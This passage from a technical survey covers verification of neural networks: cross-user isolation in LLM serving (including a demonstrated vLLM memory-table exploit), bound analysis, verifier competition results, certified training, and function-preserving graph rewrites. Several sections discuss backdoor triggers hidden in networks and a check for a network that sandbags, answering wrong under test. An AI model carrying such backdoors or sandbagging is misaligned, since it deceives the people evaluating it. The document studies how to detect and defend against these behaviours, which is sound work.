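Computing a separate scale for each token removes the leak, since each maximum and minimum then covers only one user's numbers and the result carries only that user's label. Most software for serving language models already does this for 8-bit integers because it is more accurate and can be faster on a GPU. A scale fixed before deployment also removes the leak, since it is a constant and has the neutral label, but it cannot adapt to unusual inputs.

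### What the proof leaves out

Each proof covers one fixed set of array sizes. An attacker could write a backdoor that works only at a particular size, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every variant that goes into production. The checker cannot handle graphs whose array sizes depend on users' data. The proofs also depend on the server batching and routing requests correctly and on the compiler translating the graph faithfully, so a compromised compiler could add a leak after the check. The checker does not cover timing or other side channels.

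The checker also misses information carried by sizes, because it treats them as public. When texts of different lengths share a batch, a server pads the shorter ones, often to the length of the longest. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and varied the serving setup while keeping the model and text fixed. Changing the padded length altered about 10% of the predicted labels, more than any other factor they tried.

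All of these changes occurred in classifiers based on GPT-2, an early language model, with inputs padded on the left. Extra padding moved the real words to later positions, which changed the classifier's input because it includes position. One user's long request could therefore change another user's result even though no data passed between them in the graph. Numbering positions from the first real word removed the effect.

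Batch size can also affect outputs through rounding. GPU software may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Kasa and colleagues found that changing the batch size alone never altered a label in 32-bit arithmetic. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, it shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of predicted probability. The definition of isolation above does not cover this effect because it compares only batches of the same shape.

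### Enforcing isolation while the model runs

In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the server behaves correctly. They demonstrated the danger on vLLM, which uses a table to record which blocks of GPU memory hold each request's intermediate results while the model writes a reply. They exploited a known vulnerability to make the table always return the first request's blocks. When two simulated users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!". Every operator in the model was genuine, so a check of the graph would have found nothing wrong.

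Shi and colleagues' system, GIFT (GPU Information Flow Tracking), tracks who owns the data in GPU memory during serving. An earlier system did this by inserting extra instructions into GPU programs, called kernels, which made applications 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. Shi and colleagues instead work out the flow rules in advance, which is practical because serving a language model takes a limited number of kernels with few branches. For each kernel, a person writes down which inputs can flow to which outputs. They then translate the kernel into C++ and use KLEE, a tool that runs programs on symbols instead of particular values, to verify that it has no other flows. Their library covers 29 families of kernels.

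One example is a kernel that adds a row of constants to each row of a table and applies `Relu`. If the table has B rows and H columns, conventional tracking takes 7 × B × H operations, because it follows seven instructions for every element. GIFT relies on each row having a single owner. It checks once that the constants are model parameters, then reads the owner of each input row and assigns the same owner to the matching output row. This takes 2 × B + 1 operations. For 32 rows and 4,096 columns, the count falls from 917,504 to 65.

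A separate program, the monitor, has sole control of the GPU. Before running a kernel for the serving software, the monitor applies the kernel's rule and blocks the kernel if it would mix data from two users. In the Alice and Bob attack, it would detect that the kernel was about to combine Bob's request with Alice's stored data. The monitor checks each kernel on the CPU while the GPU runs earlier ones, so the checks cause little delay. It also encrypts every result with its owner's key before returning it, and the serving software never has access to any user's text in readable form.

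GIFT reduced the number of requests a saturated server could handle by at most 4.1% with vLLM and 2.3% with DistServe, another serving system. A stricter version also protects the data from the operating system and the cloud provider, using hardware that encrypts memory. With speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster, the reduction for this version was up to 10.7%. Most of that came from the hardware, since adding GIFT to the same hardware caused a reduction of at most 2.1%.

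Shi and colleagues acknowledge that writing the rules still takes manual work. If a kernel's source is unavailable, users have to infer its rule by sampling its behaviour, and the inferred rule may be unsound. Like the Batch Isolation Checker, GIFT ignores side channels.

GIFT acts during serving, so it can read the actual memory table and array sizes, whereas the checker has to fix sizes in advance and allow for every value an index might take. But with GIFT, a fault in the model appears only when the monitor blocks a kernel. A kernel that computed one quantisation scale from several users' rows would break GIFT's rule of one owner per result, so an operator would do better to find such a kernel with the checker before deployment.

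### Why labels work for this property

These methods work on models with billions of weights because isolation depends on which data can reach an output, so the analysis can ignore what the model does with that data. The propagation rules disregard the values of nearly all weights, so a proof still holds after retraining if the graph, the array sizes, and any constants the graph uses as indices stay the same.

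It also helps that a benign model doesn't have to combine different users' data. Labels for separate users normally stay separate from the first operator to the last, so even coarse rules give a precise answer. In range analysis, by contrast, small overestimates can build up from one operator to the next until the result is useless.

This advantage disappears within a single request. Suppose each word of a prompt had its own label. Attention layers combine information from different words, so after the first one the last word would carry the labels of all the words before it. The analysis would correctly show that a password in the prompt could influence the reply, but it would show the same for every other word in every prompt. Whether the model would repeat the password depends on the values of the weights, which the labels don't reflect.

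## Bounding the values a network can compute

Labels show which inputs can influence an output, but how large the output can become depends on the weights. To bound it, an analyser has to pass descriptions of numerical values along the edges of the graph. The simplest descriptions are ranges, which were already too coarse for the exclusive-or network, where they gave a maximum of 2 instead of 1. Tighter descriptions take more computation, and much of the research on neural network verification is about getting more precision from the same amount of computation.

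### What makes a bound sound

Let N be the network, X the set of permitted inputs and ψ the set of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to show that N maps every input in X to an output in ψ. It works with abstract values, which are short descriptions of sets of actual values, such as a pair of end points. The set that an abstract value a describes is written γ(a).

For each operator f, the analyser has a rule f♯ that turns a description of the operator's inputs into a description of its outputs. The rule is sound if, for every description a,

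f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

The left side contains everything the operator could really produce, and the right side everything the new description allows. The right side may contain extra values but may not omit any. If every rule is sound, the analyser can start from a description that covers X, apply the rules in graph order, and finish with a description a_out that covers every possible output:

N(X) ⊆ γ(a_out).

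The property holds if γ(a_out) lies inside ψ. Otherwise, the network may violate the property or the result may be a false alarm.

### Intervals and lost correlations

The following network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1.

```
a = x1 + x2
b = x1 - x2
y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)
```

The largest value y can take is 2, for example when both inputs are 1. Interval analysis puts a and b in [−2, 2], each ReLU in [0, 2] and y in [0, 4], so the computed upper bound is twice the true maximum.

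y cannot reach 4, because a and b would both have to equal 2, and a is 2 only when x₂ is 1, while b is 2 only when x₂ is −1. The main weakness of intervals is that they lose correlations between values. Here, the intervals for a and b are each as tight as possible, but they do not capture the fact that a and b depend on the same x₂.

Intervals also force the input region to be a box. gelisam's example is a property about all images within a certain distance of a photograph of a fish. These images form a ball, and in many dimensions the smallest box around a ball is much larger than the ball. A single misclassified image in a corner of the box then causes a false alarm.

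Intervals have the advantage of needing little memory and time. The analyser stores two numbers for each neuron (a single number that a layer computes), and its running time grows in proportion to the number of weights.

### Zonotopes and linear bounds

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes two common abstract domains that keep some of the correlations. A zonotope represents each neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared noise variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the example, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so a = ε₁ + ε₂ and b = ε₁ − ε₂. The sum of a and b is 2ε₁, which lies in [−2, 2], whereas adding their intervals would give [−4, 4].

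Zonotopes represent addition and multiplication by weights exactly, but ReLU bends at zero and needs an approximation. For v between −2 and 2, ReLU(v) always lies between v/2 and v/2 + 1. The analyser can therefore replace it with v/2 + 1/2 + ε/2, where ε is a new noise variable. Doing this for both ReLUs gives

y = ε₁ + 1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2,

which lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound has improved from 4 to 3. The lower bound is worse than the 0 that intervals gave, so it helps to compute both.

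Linear bounds are the basis of DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used methods. They give each neuron a lower and an upper bound, each a weighted sum of other neurons plus a constant, and also a numerical range [l, u]. For additions and matrix multiplications, both bounds equal the operation itself. For r = ReLU(v), with v in [l, u], there are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, then r = v.
- If u ≤ 0, then r = 0.
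- If l < 0 < u, then λv ≤ r ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), where λ can be any number from 0 to 1.

The upper bound in the last case is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u). ReLU never rises above this line between the two points because its graph bends upwards. A neuron in this case is called *unstable* because its input may be positive or negative. The bounds lose precision only at unstable neurons.

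In the example, l is −2 and u is 2 for both ReLUs, so the upper bound is v/2 + 1. Therefore

y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = (a + b)/2 + 2.

DeepPoly then uses *back-substitution*. It replaces each neuron in the expression with that neuron's upper bound if its coefficient is positive, or its lower bound if the coefficient is negative, and continues back through the graph until only inputs remain. Here x₂ cancels, leaving y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Putting in the ranges of a and b directly would give 4 again.

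A better choice of λ would not lower this result, because the calculation uses only upper bounds. No method that approximates each ReLU separately can do better from these ranges. The bounds v ≤ r, 0 ≤ r and r ≤ v/2 + 1 enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU over its range. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, a and b are both 1, and the triangle allows each ReLU to be as high as 1.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) calls this limit on separate approximation the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier.

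Multi-neuron methods avoid the barrier by bounding several ReLUs together. In the example, a joint bound could establish y ≤ x₁ + 1, which gives the exact maximum. This is harder in a large network, which has many possible groups of neurons to consider.

### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers reduce the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose the verifier must prove y ≤ 2.5. Linear bounds give only y ≤ 3, so the verifier splits on the sign of a.

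1. If a ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0. Then y ≤ b/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which settles this case.
2. If a ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals a. Then y ≤ a + b/2 + 1, which can still be as large as 3, so the verifier also splits this case on the sign of b.
   - If b ≥ 0, then y = a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
   - If b ≤ 0, then y = a ≤ 2.

Every case now has an upper bound of 2, which is the true maximum. In this procedure, called *branch and bound*, the verifier computes a bound for each case and splits only the cases whose bound is not good enough. Here it never had to split the case a ≤ 0.

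Once the sign of every ReLU input is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function and the verifier can find its exact maximum. Branch and bound is therefore complete for such networks, given enough time. But k unstable neurons can produce 2^k cases, over a billion for k = 30, and the problem is NP-hard in general. Tighter bounds help because they settle more cases without further splitting.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0 lowers the linear bound on y from 3 to about 2.67, and splitting both ranges at 0 lowers it to 2.5. Further splits bring the bound closer to 2. Splitting works well for controllers with a few inputs, but an image may have more than 100,000.

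α,β-CROWN, one of the best-known verifiers, combines these ideas. The α part adjusts the slopes λ by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. The β part adds the conditions from splitting, such as a ≥ 0, to the bound calculation. Like most verifiers, α,β-CROWN also searches for counterexamples, since a single input that breaks the property settles the question.

### What verifiers can solve

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools in the field's annual competition. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

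| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances. It also came first in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it finished only 56 instances behind the winner.

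Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. Some of its 186 instances originally took days or never finished. Three tools have now solved all of them, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The competing teams voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, so the 94% is not a success rate for neural networks in general.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Branch and bound is a large difference between the two tools, though not the only one.

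Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result. Agate had 955, partly because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, and nnenum had 58. These totals combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so the number of times a tool "proved" something false cannot be determined from them. The results still show that a sound method can have an unsound implementation, as with the faulty range rules in ordinary compilers.

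The number of false proofs may be higher than recorded. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On one benchmark of small image classifiers, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. No tool produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which they could find one, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The competition results therefore do not show whether all of ACT's proofs are correct.

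Two other benchmarks test soundness more directly. One encodes logic formulas whose answers the designer already knows, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN made its only recorded error on the second benchmark, which its own team had proposed. A more thorough remedy, which the organisers name as a longer-term goal, would be for each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

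### Bounds for larger networks

Linear bounds take a lot of memory and computation in large networks because the analyser has to store and combine coefficients that relate neurons in different layers. Most of these coefficients are zero or repeated, so good implementations avoid storing them all. But they work out which ones to skip during every analysis, and the GPU has to wait while they do.

Scepter, which Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) present in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, makes most of these decisions in advance. The pattern of zeros and repetitions usually depends on the network's architecture, not on its weights or the input region, so Scepter works out the pattern once and generates a program that does only the remaining arithmetic. Users can rerun the program with new weights or regions. This standard compiler technique, called partial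 evaluation, leaves the bounds unchanged in exact arithmetic.

In November 2026, Singh and colleagues reported running DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any of the other DeepPoly implementations completed had about 968,000 neurons. Analysing one image on VGG-16 took about 15 minutes on a data-centre GPU, compared with 2.4 seconds for interval analysis.

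This is a record for DeepPoly, but not for VGG-16 verification in general. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on VGG-16 in the same experiments, but it solved all 18 VGG-16 instances in the competition, which used different properties and hardware.

The input region was also extremely small, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 0.000075. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record is about 50 times larger, so the region contains no other 8-bit image than the original.

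Computing bounds faster also helps with small networks, because branch and bound computes so many bounds. Singh and colleagues tested 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone, using the same input-splitting procedure with two bound-computing programs. The procedure solved all 80 with Scepter, each within 19 seconds, and 12 with auto_LiRPA, an established library, within the 25-second limit. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million subregions per second.

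### Why a robustness proof is not a safety proof

Most of the image benchmarks concern *local robustness*. Given an image x₀ that the network assigns to class t, the verifier tries to prove that

for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, the network assigns x to class t.

The usual aim is to rule out adversarial examples. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and ε = 2/255, the region contains up to 10²¹⁴⁷ different 8-bit images, far too many to test individually. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size, and the proof covers only those in the region.

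A backdoor trigger can easily lie outside the region that a robustness proof covers. The checkerboard patch that triggered the backdoors in the earlier experiments changes a few pixels a great deal, whereas a typical robustness region lets every pixel change slightly. A network could therefore be provably robust around every image in a test set and still have a backdoor that the patch triggers. Robustness also does not imply that an answer is right. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, a proof may only establish that it makes the same mistake on all similar images.

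Verifiers can prove broader properties when someone can define the dangerous situations numerically. The inputs to ACAS Xu are measurements such as distances and angles, so "an intruder is directly ahead and approaching" can be written as ranges of input values. Another benchmark in the competition, cersyve, concerns safety guarantees over a controller's entire bounded state space. Three tools solved all 12 of its instances, but the controllers had only two to six state variables and the networks a few thousand parameters. No one has a comparable numerical definition of the images that contain a pedestrian, or of the requests that a language model should refuse.

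The safeNLP benchmark shows how difficult the same approach is to apply to language. Part of it is about recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can disclose that it is not. The designers generated variants of each sentence and used a language model to turn each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then drew the smallest box that contains these embeddings. The property to verify is that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

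The two leading tools settled all 1,080 instances, finding that the property held in 418 and failed in 662. A failure may occur at an embedding that no actual sentence produces. A proof covers only the classifier, and a new paraphrase might have an embedding outside the box.

### Range analysis for toy safety properties

gelisam's two demonstrations from March 2026 use intervals for properties that are closer to safety concerns, on networks small enough for anyone to state the property exactly. In the first, a display shows the network's inputs as a grid and marks its few mistakes in red. The property is that no mistake may fall in the top row. Finding the individual mistakes would take exponential time, but range analysis can check the whole row at once.

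The second demonstration, the sandbagging check, looks for an addition problem that the network gets wrong in every context, whether under test or in use. Intervals suit this check because the correct sum does not depend on context, so the verifier can cover all contexts with one input range and check that the resulting output range excludes the correct sum.

gelisam entered this project in a hackathon on AI manipulation, where 24 of the 65 submissions tried to measure whether a model was deceptive. By gelisam's account, it was the only one of these that promised never to label an unsafe model as safe.

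That guarantee depends on how sandbagging is defined. A network could answer one addition problem wrongly everywhere, answer all the others correctly in use, and fail half of them under test. It would pass the check despite plainly sandbagging. A definition that allowed for occasional mistakes would have to compare error rates between contexts, which is a harder property to prove with ranges.

gelisam is open about other limits, besides the false alarms and the wide ranges on attention layers. The top-row property is contrived, chosen to show that analyses designed for code can also work on weights. The mathematics does not represent intention, only its effects on the answers. To get networks that the verifier would accept, gelisam had to modify backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how training should change each weight.

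### Training networks to be easy to verify

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for a simple one-dimensional dataset of three points, interval analysis cannot prove any ReLU network completely robust, whatever its shape or weights. Networks with a single hidden layer can be completely robust on such data, so the limit comes from interval analysis.

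For example, suppose a network must classify the points −1, 0 and 1, where 0 belongs to a different class from the other two. The network can compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and assign x to the class of 0 when the result is below 1/2. This classifier is robust to any change in the points smaller than 1/2. But if x lies in [−r, r], interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU within [0, r] and their sum within [0, 2r], although |x| never exceeds r. Interval arithmetic can therefore prove robustness around 0 only for changes smaller than 1/4.

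As the example suggests, the theorem rules out complete proofs but allows useful partial ones. The paper also cites an earlier positive result, that networks with two hidden layers can approximate functions in a form that can be analysed with intervals. The two results are compatible because an approximation can have a small error.

*Certified training* addresses these limits in practice by training the network to be easy to verify. Ordinary training calculates an error from the network's output on each example. Certified training also calculates an error from the worst output the bounds allow in a region around the example. Interval calculations are simple arithmetic, so training can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds, for example by relying less on terms that cancel. If the network in the first example computed ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) instead, intervals would give its exact maximum, 2,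 but it would be a different function.

Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark that shows the benefits and drawbacks of certified training. The table gives results for six image classifiers trained this way. Standard accuracy is the share of test images the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN could also prove the answer stays the same throughout the region. Each network had 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

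| Images and region size ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

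Making a network robust over a larger region lowers its standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 reduced accuracy by about 26 percentage points, and α,β-CROWN could still certify only about a third of the images at 8/255.

Timeouts make some of the comparisons uncertain. At ε = 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the ordinary one, but it also has more than twice as many timeouts. If α,β-CROWN had proved every case that timed out, the wide network would have reached 74.6% and the ordinary one 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust than the ordinary one but harder to verify.

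Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 cases timed out. The competition used 60 cases from this collection, deliberately including many of the slow and unsolved ones. α,β-CROWN did best, solving 38 of the 60 (63.3%).

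## Rewriting a graph without changing its function

If a proved bound shows that part of a graph never affects the output, a compiler can safely delete that part. Such a deletion is one of many function-preserving rewrites, most of which are meant to make networks faster. Each rewrite's rule consists of a pattern to look for, a side condition that must hold, and a replacement.

### Rules on a small graph

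In the graph below, everything except X and the computed values is a constant.

```
S   = Mul(K, L)         // K = 2, L = 3
A   = MatMul(X, W)
D   = Sigmoid(A)        // no other node uses D
B   = Add(A, b)
E   = Mul(B, S)
Out = Relu(E)
```

Constant folding computes S in advance and stores the number 6 in its place. The compiler then removes D, which is not the output and which no other node reads. Next, it can fuse the matrix multiplication and the addition:

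- Pattern: `Add(MatMul(X, W), b)`
- Side condition: X and W are two-dimensional, b is a single row, and no other node uses the result of `MatMul`
- Replacement: `Gemm(X, W, b)`

The last part of the condition holds only because the compiler has already removed D, which also read A. Finally, 6(XW + b) equals X(6W) + 6b, so the compiler can fold the multiplication by 6 into the weights. Two operators now do the work of six:

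```
E   = Gemm(X, W6, b6)   // W6 = 6W, b6 = 6b
Out = Relu(E)
```

Side conditions can be hard to get right. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from XLA, a widely used compiler for neural networks. A padding operator adds zeros around an image before a convolution processes it. The convolution can also add its own padding, so XLA merges the two operators by adding the amounts. It does this only if the padding operator puts no zeros between the pixels and the convolution does not spread the pixels apart. In a comment in XLA's source, the developers write that composing the two in general is difficult and that they chose not to work it out.

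Their caution reduces speed somewhat, but a condition that is too loose would make the compiler produce wrong networks. Arora and colleagues proved that a more general rule is correct. For example, if the convolution spreads pixels i positions apart, p zeros from the padding operator and l from the convolution combine to l + i · p zeros.

The code that applies a correct rule can also be faulty. MLIR, a framework for building compilers, places few restrictions on what a rewrite may do. *Precise Control of Compilers* (Lücke, 2024) explains that MLIR relies solely on run-time checks to enforce even the basic requirement that every value has one definition. Lücke developed a static analysis that checks a set of rewrites for such errors before anyone uses them.

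### Keeping every equivalent form

Applying a useful rewrite rule too early can prevent a better one from applying. When simplifying (a × 2)/2, a compiler might first replace a × 2 with a ≪ 1, a bit shift that has the same effect on integers and is often faster. The result, (a ≪ 1)/2, no longer matches the rule that would have cancelled the 2s and left a.

TASO, a system from 2019, searched for good sequences of rewrites. *Equality Saturation for Tensor Graph Superoptimization* (Yang, Phothilimthana and colleagues, 2021) describes Tensat, which avoids choosing a sequence by storing expressions in an e-graph, a structure that groups equal expressions into classes. Applying a rule adds the new form to the class of the old one and deletes nothing.

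In the example, a × 2 and a ≪ 1 share a class, and the division takes that class as its input. The e-graph therefore represents both versions of the whole expression but stores the division only once. The cancelling rule still matches, so a joins the class of the whole expression. The program keeps applying rules until they add nothing new, which gives the method its name, *equality saturation*. It then extracts the form that minimizes a user-supplied cost function.

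TASO searched for 1,226 seconds and made the image classifier NasNet-A 1.9% faster, while Tensat took 10.6 seconds and made it 7.3% faster.

An e-graph may grow too quickly to reach saturation. One of Tensat's rules takes two matrix multiplications with the same input, joins their weight matrices, multiplies once and splits the result. If N multiplications share an input, the rule can create about N² new ones in the first round and N⁴ in the second. Yang and colleagues therefore limit how many rounds use such rules, so Tensat does not always keep every equivalent form. *Unleashing the Power of Equality Saturation for Tensor Program Superoptimization* (2026) extends the method to decisions about how to divide a computation into small tiles.

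A false rewrite rule puts unequal expressions into the same class of an e-graph, and the error spreads to every expression that uses them.

### Proving rules for every shape

TASO built its rules from a set of basic equalities that its developers had checked only on small tensors of fixed size. A tensor is an array with any number of axes, and that number is its *rank*. Arora and colleagues show why checking a few cases is not enough.

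A rewrite rule can be correct for tensors of rank 1 but wrong for tensors of rank 2. Suppose a rank-1 tensor has four elements, Y₀ to Y₃. One expression keeps the first half and then sets everything after the first element to zero, which gives (Y₀, 0). Another keeps every second element, starting with Y₀, and then applies the same zeroing operator, with the same result. A rule that replaces one expression with the other is correct at rank 1. At rank 2, however, the operator zeroes only the elements whose row and column numbers, counting from 0, are both at least 1, so the rest of the first row keeps its values. The element beside Y₀₀ is then Y₀₁ in the first expression and Y₀₂ in the second, so the two expressions are not equivalent.

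TensorRight proves that rewrite rules hold for tensors of every rank and size. It treats sizes as unknown integers, which an automatic solver can handle without trying each size. For ranks, Arora and colleagues proved that every rule in their language has some rank k such that the rule holds at every rank if it holds at all ranks up to k. TensorRight calculates k and gives the solver one problem for each case up to k.

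XLA's developers had relied on unit tests to check these rules. TensorRight could express 121 of the 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier and proved 115, almost all in less than a second each. TASO's method could express 14 and prove 6. TensorRight cannot express operators such as `Reshape`, whose effect depends on the order in which a tensor stores its elements.

Later systems differ in which tensor shapes their proofs cover. *Axon* (2026) adapts TensorRight's method to check its own transformations. Its proofs cover tensors of every size, but only when the rank is known. They also treat tensor elements as real numbers, so an equality they prove can fail once a computer rounds the values. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean and makes a tensor's shape part of its type. A proof can then start with single numbers and add one axis at a time, so it covers all shapes.

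### When a compiler may delete a branch

Suppose someone has added a hidden behaviour g to an ordinary network f, so that

y = f(x) + s(x) · g(x), where s(x) = ReLU(t(x) − c).

Here t(x) measures how closely the input matches a trigger, and c is a threshold. The branch adds nothing to the output unless t(x) is greater than c.

If an analyser proves that t(x) ≤ c for every permitted input, s(x) is always 0. If g(x) is also always finite, the compiler can replace s(x) · g(x) with 0, and therefore y with f(x). If no other node uses t or g, the compiler removes them, just as it removed D in the small graph.

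Now suppose that some permitted input x* gives t(x*) > c, and that g(x*) is not zero. Then y(x*) and f(x*) differ, so deleting the branch would change the network's output. No sequence of function-preserving rules can turn y into f, because each step leaves the output at x* unchanged. Equality saturation with sound rules will therefore never put f(x) in the same class as y, however long it runs.

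Function-preserving rewriting can remove parts of a graph that provably have no effect on its output, but it cannot remove a behaviour that some input triggers. If a patch on an ordinary image triggers a backdoor, removing the backdoor requires changing the network's function.

The compiler may also have to keep a dead branch. Suppose t(x) is the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose true maximum is 2. If c is 2.5, the branch is dead. Interval and linear bounds are too loose to prove this, but branch and bound is precise enough. If c is 1.5, the input (1, 1) activates the branch, so no bound can justify deleting it.

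Whether a branch is dead depends on which inputs are permitted. A branch whose trigger needs pixel values outside the permitted range is dead, and deleting it also protects the owner if an invalid image ever reaches the network. But a branch that detects and rejects invalid images is dead for the same reason, so a compiler that assumes valid inputs could delete this safeguard and its rewrite would still be correct.

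### Removing neurons that are always inactive

A ReLU neuron is a small branch of the same kind, since it adds w · ReLU(z) to each neuron in the next layer and contributes nothing when z ≤ 0. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, call a neuron *stable* if z never changes sign over the permitted inputs. They delete neurons that are always inactive. A neuron that is always active passes z on unchanged, so they merge its weights with those of the next layer.

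Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and five ReLUs. One is ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 2), which is always 0. Three more are always active. After the simplification, the first output is

y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

with one ReLU left out of five. To keep the usual arrangement of layers, the final version puts back two ReLUs that are always active, which still makes it smaller than the original.

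Deciding exactly whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard, so Zhong and colleagues use linear bounds, which may miss some stable neurons but do not mistake an unstable neuron for a stable one. On verification benchmarks, their method reduced the number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average and up to 95. α,β-CROWN then ran 1.5 times faster on average, and another verifier, VeriNet, proved 25.9% more properties.

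These reductions hold only for the input region that the verifier is checking. The smaller network can replace the original in that proof, but it may behave differently outside that region. Compressing a network for general use requires neurons that are stable over its whole input domain. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) searches for such neurons with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method. It found more of them in networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

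Whole layers can be removed in the same way. According to *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021), a layer whose neurons are all active can be merged into the next one. If a layer's neurons are all inactive, the whole network can be replaced with a constant.

### Checking a compiled graph against its source

Rewrite rules can also show that two graphs compute the same function, which helps analysts find a branch that a compromised compiler has added. An analyst puts the original and compiled graphs into one e-graph and applies sound rules. If both outputs are then in the same equivalence class, the graphs are equivalent. If not, the compiler may have changed the function, or the analyst may be missing a rule. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) uses this approach to compare a model split across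 several devices with its single-device version.

Two independently written implementations differ in more ways, and writing rules for all of them by hand is impractical. In *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026) present Emerge, which creates rules as needed. They used it to compare models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with the faster versions in vLLM.

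Emerge runs both graphs on the same inputs and looks for nodes with nearly equal values. For each promising pair, it proposes a general rule that would explain the match. In GPT-2, for example, the two libraries use different operators for the same matrix multiplication and store the weights in transposed form, so Emerge proposes a rule relating them. It uses a solver to prove rules about simple arithmetic or rearranging tensors, and tests rules about fused kernels and complex operators such as softmax on random inputs.

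Emerge found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones, all of which developers confirmed. In one of the new bugs, vLLM left out a scaling step that an early Qwen model needs for long inputs. Matching the outputs of a correct pair of implementations took Emerge from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to almost 6 minutes for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Zhan and colleagues' claim that these matches confirm full functional equivalence is too strong where a match depends on rules that have only passed random tests. A kernel with a hidden trigger would almost certainly pass those tests too. Emerge missed two of the known bugs because they were in branches that its inputs did not activate, and it could miss a dormant backdoor for the same reason. Emerge is good for finding accidental errors, but security against a malicious compiler would require proving every rule.

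### Removing LayerNorm

Rewriting can also put a network into a form that is easier to study. LayerNorm, an operator in many language models, takes a list of numbers x and computes

γ · (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ is the mean of the list, σ is its standard deviation, and γ and β are trained constants. Function-preserving rewrites can fold everything except the division by σ into neighbouring layers. The division has to stay because σ depends on the input. It also complicates interpretability research, since almost every component of the model influences σ and, through it, the components that follow.

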